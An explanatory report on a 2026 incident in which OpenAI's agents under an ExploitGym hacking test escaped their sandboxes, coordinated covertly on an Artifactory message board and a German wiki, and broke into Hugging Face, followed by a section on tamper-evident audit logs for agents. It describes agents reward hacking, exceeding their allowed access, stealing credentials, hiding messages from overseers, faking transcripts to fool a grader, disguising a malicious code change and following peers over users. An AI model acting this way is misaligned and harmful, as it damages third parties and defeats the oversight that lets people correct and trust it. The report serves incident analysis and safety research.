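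The incident involved two OpenAI models. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers on 9 July, during the test. The other was a research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the attacking agents to the research model.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact the other agents. But the sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install tools without going online. Artifactory itself could go online to fetch packages.

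Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

### Escapes in May and June

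Agents had been getting around the restrictions for two months by then. According to OpenAI's full report, published on 26 August, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

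On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the internal network. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

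OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage did not realize how significant the agents' communication was. The security team did treat the outage as a break-in. It blocked the agents' known route to administrator control and removed exposed credentials, and OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. More than six weeks passed between the team's observation in late May and the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers, so the title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate.

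### From the message board to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages in Artifactory. Late that evening, one of them set up what became the main message board and asked for help with a task it could not solve. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents were posting there.

Agents also got back onto the internet by exploiting new flaws in Artifactory. On 9 July they took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The program did not require a login, and the agents used it as a base outside OpenAI for the rest of the attack.

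Some agents had inferred that Hugging Face might store material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the web, and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 of these tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two. The next day, a Saturday, agents used accounts exposed this way to upload malicious datasets, which made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and later run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers that work as one system).

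At about 01:30 UTC on Sunday, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The shutdown almost certainly wasn't a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. Activity dropped sharply, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July.

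### What the numbers count

Four figures appear in most descriptions of the attack. They measure different things, and they come from two separate sets of records.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part in the main message board | 8–13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
| Over 70,000 | Messages and files on the board | 8–13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
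| About 700 | Agents from the board that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 17,600 | Agents' actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct | 9–13 July | Hugging Face |

An "agent" here is one run of a model on one task, so the 1,200 agents were not 1,200 different AI systems. They were a small share of the tens of thousands of runs that OpenAI had started. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board as the attack gathered pace, and that over 90% of them took part.

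The 70,000 figure includes both messages and files, though it is often reported as a number of messages. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 5,000 files from that week, and estimate that their software missed a few thousand more. The same data contain about 1.2 million separate entries, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. Much of the rest was about other ways to cheat on the test.

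The 1,200 figure is more reliable than the 700, because a simple text search can find the transcripts of agents that used the board, but somebody has to judge whether an agent took part in an attack. Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious tests. To check coverage, the investigators traced 100 random messages back to the agents that posted them, and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The attack clearly involved hundreds of agents, even if 700 is somewhat off.

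Hugging Face's 17,600 comes from the other side of the attack. While its staff were stopping the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the hijacked program at Modal, then matched these with the company's own server logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of this work, which also groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related steps. An animated replay, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to precisely that:

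| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Of the 17,613 actions, 28% took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got anything out of Hugging Face's servers, so it would be wrong to describe all 17,613 as attacks on the company. But the total omits any actions recorded in logs that Hugging Face could not retrieve, and most of what the agents did inside OpenAI.

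The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, just under four and a half days. The agents spent only about half of that time inside Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues date the first reading of files from its servers to about 04:40 on 11 July, a little under two and a half days before the last recovered action. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives the length of the attack as six days. That figure matches the number of dates on which the investigators followed the message board, but the agents spent less time than that attacking Hugging Face.

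### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out signs of trouble from the daily noise in its security logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a combination of such signs revealed the break-in. The disclosure came out on Thursday 16 July and dates the detection to "earlier this week", so the company probably noticed on the Monday, about two days after the agents got in. The company also promised that serious alerts would now reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

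The company then had to work out what the intruder had done. It wanted AI agents to go through the log of more than 17,000 events, and it first tried leading commercial models. This meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no provider's filter could block the investigators' requests. The stolen credentials in the logs also stayed inside the company, which would have been a good reason to use such a model even if the commercial ones had worked.

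The investigators used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted. They also reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that the company had also used GLM 5.2 to detect the attack. However, the disclosure credits GLM 5.2 only with the analysis afterwards and does not name the model that sorts the security logs.

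Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on Hugging Face's site four days later, turned this advice into a practical guide. The advice suits Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, but it is still sensible, because a company in the middle of a break-in has no time to argue with a provider about its filters.

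Alternatively, providers can approve trusted defenders in advance and relax the filters for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a program of this kind after the attack. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, but complained that its investigators had to obey a usage policy while the attacker did not. It did not yet know that OpenAI itself had removed the filters from the attacking models.

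### What the agents reached

Hugging Face mainly lost its own secrets rather than customer data. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on the live site and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and internal messaging.

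Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. They also read some technical records about searches on the dataset server. The company found no tampering with the public models, datasets or apps on its site, and its published software was clean.

On 13 July, however, the agents changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which set off the repository's automatic checks. Nobody merged it, and it never reached the live system. A change that reached the live system could have affected people who knew nothing about the test.

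"Accessed" is also a mild word for what agents did with some of the data. They used public pages on Hugging Face to move private files, in at least one case after encrypting them. One GPT-5.6 agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

The attack also harmed others. In a 28 July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. The agents used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. Modal said the agents had not compromised its platform, and OpenAI's report supports this, since the agents had exploited one customer's unprotected program.

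By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's own test

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. It suggested that somebody might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, or used an open model that had none. It also noted that the software running the agents looked like a tool for security research. When Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story on 20 July, the attacker was still unknown.

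OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own network led its security team to the agents. The team found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files and, on 20 July, asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack. It also told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server had turned up in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail of the story.

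OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day. It wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI linked it to that activity. The Record questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack at all without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI probably would have found the stolen credentials, since the alert that led to them had nothing to do with Hugging Face. But without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI would have found it much harder to establish how the credentials had been used, at least quickly.

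Later accounts changed several parts of OpenAI's first statement. It had called the second model "pre-release", which suggests a planned release, but a week later OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The statement had also called the test environment "highly isolated" without mentioning the escapes in May and June. The security team may not have known the full history yet, but some OpenAI staff had seen parts of it at the time.

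OpenAI and Hugging Face both said at first that the agents had gone to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that clues about how OpenAI graded the test were probably the bigger attraction. OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The largest revision was to the number of agents involved. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), referred to "the agent", as though there had been only one. This was a natural reading of the company's evidence, since commands from many agents had passed through the same hijacked program. OpenAI first described the message board publicly at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The figure of 700 attackers came three weeks later, from the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

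Hugging Face could not tell from the logs it had who was attacking or how many agents were involved. OpenAI's transcripts would have shown both.

### The agents on a German wiki

Besides Artifactory, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit but hardly anyone still did. Reuters broke the story after a group of outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across the activity in late August. They had been searching the internet for signs of AI agents doing things they were not supposed to do.

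According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, twelve days after the first note in Artifactory. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity increased sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. When the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began making backup copies with names starting in ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

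The figures for this episode vary too. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers reconstructed roughly 18,000 posts, as tbreak points out. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had used the wiki for about two months, but Willison's dates span less than six weeks.

The researchers could not determine which task the agents were working on. The agents seem to have used DseWiki to gain an advantage, though OpenAI meant to block them from writing anything on the internet at the time. Anyone could edit the wiki, so they did not have to break in. The harm was mostly a vandalized site and a moderator's wasted time.

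OpenAI and the researchers both treat the wiki as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This is reasonable for the break-in itself, but the behavior was much the same and began in the same month. OpenAI's August summary mentioned that agents would leave notes in "some external system" during training, but didn't name a site.

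Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down, but they may have stopped because the training run ended. If Willison is right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face and more than two months before the public did.

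## Why did the agents attack, and did any of them object?

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI graded their test, according to the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Some questioned the attack in writing and a few refused to join it, but investigators found none that tried to tell a human. Most of this comes from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, whose researchers saw transcripts that the public has not seen.

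### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They planned one two-day visit to OpenAI at the end of July but returned twice in August, largely because their data had gaps.

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, they took random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple text search for the board's address. The two sets partly overlapped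 and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

Each transcript included the agent's raw chain of thought, meaning its written reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the full set twelve times, looking for a different behavior each time, such as attacking Hugging Face or thinking of alerting humans. The model picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model wrote up the results, and the researchers checked what they could. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free.

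OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases the rest. The researchers could not run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack.

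The exclusion of training is the most serious gap for explaining why the agents attacked, since a model gets its habits from training. A commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to the report by Wijk and colleagues by criticizing OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

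### How many agents objected?

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board are counted as attackers, including some that only helped, for example by searching the web for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Of the other 500, some had stopped running before the attack began and others were working on different ways to cheat, so not all of them refused.

An explainer website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, reports that at least twenty agents wondered whether they should take part, and quotes three that wondered whether to warn humans. These are the site's own counts, not METR's. The site counted doubts about any of the cheating or hacking, so fewer agents may have questioned the attack itself. It also relied on public material, which contains only a small part of what the agents wrote.

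Far more than twenty agents probably noticed that something was wrong. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew their behavior was unintended, and found that the agents often said so. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The sample was small, but if it was typical of the 1,200 agents, a great many of them knew.

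Very few agents wrote about telling a human. A search of every transcript returned ten possible cases, of which three to six were genuine, and none of those agents warned a human. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. A third, which had found a private key in some logs, warned the other agents on the message board instead.

Agents that saw no way to reach a human did not look for a way, although they had internet access. One agent had found e-mail credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset, but only to ask for access. It asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the e-mail as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). In its reasoning, the first agent called the objector 38148C. The objector may have taken part in the break-in itself, because an agent with the same name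 had found the Hugging Face tokens and was the first to read files from the company's servers.

Some agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognized that the datasets were malicious and stayed out of the attack. OpenAI quotes another that called the attack "clearly unethical" and said, "We won't." OpenAI also says that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, but doesn't say how many. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a more typical case, in which an agent decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its stolen access.

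Another reader on LessWrong wanted the name of the agent that stayed out of the attack, so that people could honor it. But hundreds of other runs of the same models joined in, and whether a run refused may have depended on small differences in what it had read by then.

### What the counts can show

A model does not have to write down everything that influences its next step, so an agent whose transcript never mentions ethics may still have considered them. The count of three to six agents that considered a warning is therefore a minimum.

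The finding that no agent sent a warning is firmer, because sending one takes a tool call, which the transcripts would normally record. But the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board and almost none from agents that never used it, so the search could have missed a warning from one of those agents.

The counts also depend on how strictly GPT-5.6 Sol applied its instructions. The search for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts found at least 20% under a narrow reading and around 50% under earlier, looser criteria. No similar comparison exists for the agents that considered a warning, but the true number would have to be many times higher for them to be more than a small minority. Fifty would be about 4% of the agents on the board.

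### Cheating for a score

The leading explanation for the attack is reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. If cheating earns a high score, training makes cheating more likely too. In an example from OpenAI, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

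OpenAI found much more elaborate cheats in the training behind this incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the library, and received a high score. Another had to set a post on a mock social media site to a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time there. In a later review, OpenAI found that such probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the agents' July scores were presumably not used to train them. If reward hacking explains the attack, the agents were repeating habits that earlier scores had strengthened.

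In a commentary for Fortune, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026) gave the early explanation that the models had decided to steal the answers to get a high score. In August, OpenAI still described looking up solutions online as a main reason for the attack. But many of the agents already had the answers days before it.

ExploitGym computes each answer, or flag, from details of the task and a value called a seed. Soon after the main board opened, an agent suggested that OpenAI had kept the public default seed, which would let anyone calculate the flags. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. According to a summary by Wijk and colleagues, the agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

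They didn't trust it, because under the rules in the ExploitGym paper, a flag counts only if the agent captured it through the specified flaw. The agents expected a grader to check their transcripts for this. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag some other way, since its transcript now contained the evidence. So they began looking for ways to fool the grader, such as replacing hard targets with easier ones or faking their logs. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says this search eventually led them to Hugging Face, where they believed they could find the details they needed. They especially hoped to find records of earlier test runs.

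Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get around a check they expected the test to run, but OpenAI's version checked only the flag. Any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

Wijk and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. It could assign several motives to one agent.

| Reason for joining, as labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents out of 100 |
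|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the grader as the main motive in about 60 of the 100 cases, and solutions or records in about 30. The researchers did not have time to check the labels closely, and an agent could use old records for either purpose. The flags are better evidence, because an agent that can already calculate its answer has little reason to steal it.

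### Careless people, misaligned models or a crowd?

Some accounts focus mainly on the people who ran the test. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that people chose the goal, the tools and the permissions, and says the agents' actions do not prove a general hostile goal. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the warning signs OpenAI missed.

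OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model tries to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

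That last result supports both sides. OpenAI had left out a safeguard that was easy to add, but it made such a difference only because the model was inclined to break in without it. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to when their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) sees the attack as "exactly what has been predicted" about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not want. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives her personal view that it was a major warning shot. The best evidence for misalignment is that agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and continued anyway. OpenAI also calls their actions misaligned.

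The transcripts contain little sign of hostility to Hugging Face or to people in general. Agents rarely wrote about hiding from humans, and most of their deception was aimed at the grader. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its test targets. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, even though it could have done the company more harm. However, its run ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

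Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the others, so trying to pass their own tests doesn't fully explain their behavior. One had a large budget left when other agents urged it to end its run so that they could learn about the grader. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it was poisoned, so it may not have seen this as much of a sacrifice. Others set up scripts to report on the grader after their own runs had ended, when the information could no longer help them. The agent that invented these scripts deleted its own just before submitting, because the script might have made it fail the task.

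Group behavior might explain this generosity, which reward hacking alone does not. OpenAI says one cause of the attack was that agents adopted one another's goals, and it believes their unauthorized teamwork grew out of training that taught models to work together. In one case, an agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for that. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, though neither had the authority to approve the action, and the first continued, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

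Wijk and colleagues found the same pattern. An agent that knew the attack was outside its task wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. While analyzing the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that a malicious change to Hugging Face's code might be less worrying because the other agents had approved it.

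Agents could also misbehave on their own. On 13 May, an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file it needed, and OpenAI's account mentions no encouragement from others. The agent that opened the main board in July had already spent hours looking for a way to cheat through Artifactory.

The crowd's effect is hard to measure because almost all the transcripts come from agents that used the board. An obvious experiment would be to give the research model the same impossible tasks without the board and see how often it attacked anyone, but Wijk and colleagues had no access to the model.

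On present evidence, the best explanation is that reward hacking led agents to begin looking outside the test and the board led hundreds to join in. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, which had trained the model to be persistent and then tested its hacking without the monitor that would probably have caught it.

### Is "attacked" the right word?

The title of OpenAI's first public statement, in July, referred mildly to a "security incident during model evaluation". Willison (2026) called the event an "accidental cyberattack". Schneier's (2026) title, *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face*, attributed the attack to the company, while Toner described it as "conceived, designed, and executed by AI". By late August, OpenAI was calling it the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization".

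The agents' actions amounted to an attack, even though the word suggests that somebody wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the intrusion, and the agents were looking for information about a test. But they used other people's credentials, exploited unknown flaws and kept a channel open for further commands. One described its malicious change to Hugging Face's code as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". Hugging Face had to revoke credentials and rebuild machines.

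OpenAI did not intend the attack, so "accidental" describes the company's part accurately. The word does not fit what the agents did, because they worked for days to get in, and some wrote that they should not. "OpenAI's cyberattack" makes clear who was running the agents but also implies that the company meant to do it. *The Hugging Face Incident* says that human attackers would have committed several felonies. That conveys how serious the acts were, but such crimes usually depend on what the accused knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a language model.

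"Attacked" is a fair word for what OpenAI's agents did, but a buyer who reads it in Wizard Watcher's launch release may think the agents had a grudge against their target, when they were trying to cheat on a test.

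## How does an audit trail for an AI agent work?

A tamper-evident audit trail links its records together so that later changes can be detected. Linking doesn't help with entries that were false when the agent's software wrote them, or with actions that nobody recorded. Much of the 2026 research on agent logs is about these two problems.

### What a record holds

Suppose the shop owner from the earlier example rents a helper agent from a software vendor, which runs the agent and keeps its log. She asks it to clear out some test orders, and it empties her live orders table instead. A good record of the deletion might look like this, with made-up details:

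| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:03:09 UTC |
| Agent and model | Shop helper 2.1, with the model's name and version |
| Acting for | The shop's owner |
| Shown to the model | Her request, and a settings file that lists both databases |
| Tool call and arguments | `run_sql`, database `shop_live`, `DELETE FROM orders;` |
| Permission relied on | The shop application's database login |
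| Human approval | Owner, 14:02:58, for database `shop_test` |
| Result | Success, 5,210 rows deleted |

The owner approved a deletion in the test database, and the agent ran it on the live one. An investigator can spot this only if the record includes the tool call's arguments. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between actions that appear in a log and actions that an investigator can reconstruct from it. An entry that read only "run_sql, success" would show that the agent had run SQL, but not which command it ran or on which database. They also prove that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds.

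A July draft of a proposed standard from IETF (2026), written by employees of AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, lists the minimum that an audit record must hold. This includes the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the decision to allow or refuse it. The list omits arguments such as the recipient of an e-mail, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a later version still leaves them out.

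A provider can change the model behind a name, so the name alone may not identify the version. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that records the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. The tool also stores everything the harness sent to the model before each reply. An investigator would need that record to find out whether a misleading document had led to the deletion.

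It also matters when the software writes the record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard, proposes marking each record as written before, during or after the action. A record written before the deletion, unlike one written afterwards, can show that a permission check came first. It may also be the only record if the harness crashes halfway through the deletion.

Designers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) deliberately leaves it out because it varies between models, it may contain private material, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out is reasonable when the goal is to establish who did what. But without the reasoning, Wijk and colleagues could hardly have worked out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

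The agent's own closing summary is a poor substitute for an audit trail. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that they mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, so most of the omission is due to brevity. Still, the summary could easily leave out the deletion.

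### Where to capture it

The easiest place to capture records is the harness, because every tool call already passes through it. But then the software under investigation writes the evidence. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

Such records can be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies missing for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Most harnesses did better. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. Nothing in the 33 records revealed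 the problem.

A gateway, a separate program that passes tool calls on to the tools, records the calls so that the agent does not control the recording. It can also refuse a call, but it misses any action that does not go through it. Kuan, the developer of halo-record, argues in *Show HN* (posting as brian_kuan) that a gateway misses database reads and file writes that an agent makes in its own code. Scripts cause a similar problem. In one experiment in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), an agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through a tool that ran many operations in one call. The gateway logged the text of each script but did not record the actions in it separately.

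The target system, such as the database or the cloud service, can record the request it received. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want services to keep such records because they don't depend on the agent's account. But the shop's database, like Hugging Face's servers, would have no record of the agent's goal or of what the owner approved. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) notes that it might not even show that an agent was involved. And if the database keeps its log in its own storage, deleting that storage also deletes the log.

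Some researchers capture records in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file and network connection on the machine. *AgentSight* (2025) does this to link an agent's exchanges with its model to what the computer then does. In *AgentLoupe* (2026), Bao, Liu and colleagues report that AgentSight loses this link when an action runs later or in an unrelated process. Their tool labels each exchange and carries the label through files and processes, with an average slowdown below 8%. A kernel recorder still cannot show what a remote service did with a request.

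### How a hash chain exposes a change

Wherever the records come from, somebody could edit them later. A hash chain makes that harder to hide. Its formula is

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

where r(i) is the i-th record, H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each record's hash therefore depends on that record and on every record before it. The usual choice for H is SHA-256, which turns any data into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

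Here is the log of the shop's deletion, reduced to four records. The hashes are made up and cut to four characters, and the chain starts from h(0) = 0000.

| i | Record r(i) | Hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, owner asks for the test orders to go | 8c1f |
| 2 | 14:02:41, agent reads the database settings | 41d7 |
| 3 | 14:02:58, owner approves deletion on `shop_test` | e09a |
| 4 | 14:03:09, agent deletes all orders on `shop_live` | b356 |

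The vendor would look much better if the owner had approved the deletion on the live database. Suppose a vendor employee changes `shop_test` to `shop_live` in record 3. Anyone who checks the log computes H(41d7 ‖ altered record 3) and gets, say, 5f22 instead of e09a, so the chain breaks at record 3. If the employee also replaces e09a with 5f22, the chain breaks at record 4 instead, because H(5f22 ‖ record 4) is 7ac4 and the log has b356.

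The employee can replace that hash too. The log now ends in 7ac4, all four links are correct, and the owner appears to have approved the deletion of her own orders. Rebuilding a chain like this needs no password or key, and a computer can do it almost instantly.

Removing the last record is even easier, because the first three still link correctly and end in e09a. The log then shows an approval with no deletion after it.

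Nobody can detect either change from the log file alone. The owner could detect both if she had received the number of records and the latest hash, 4 and b356, on the day of the deletion. A digital signature on the latest hash also helps, but only against someone who can access the log but not the signing key. The vendor has the key, so it can sign the rebuilt chain. If it signs after every record, its old signature on e09a also stays valid when record 4 disappears. The owner can detect these changes only if the later hash or signature is stored somewhere the vendor can't change it.

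Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these weaknesses on an invented log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted events at ten positions, and a plain chain detected the change at nine. It missed the change to the last event because their design stores each event's hash only in the next event, and the last event has none after it. When they forked the log, giving it two different histories from the same starting point, the plain chain detected none of the forks. Comparing the logs with hashes published earlier on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, revealed all ten.

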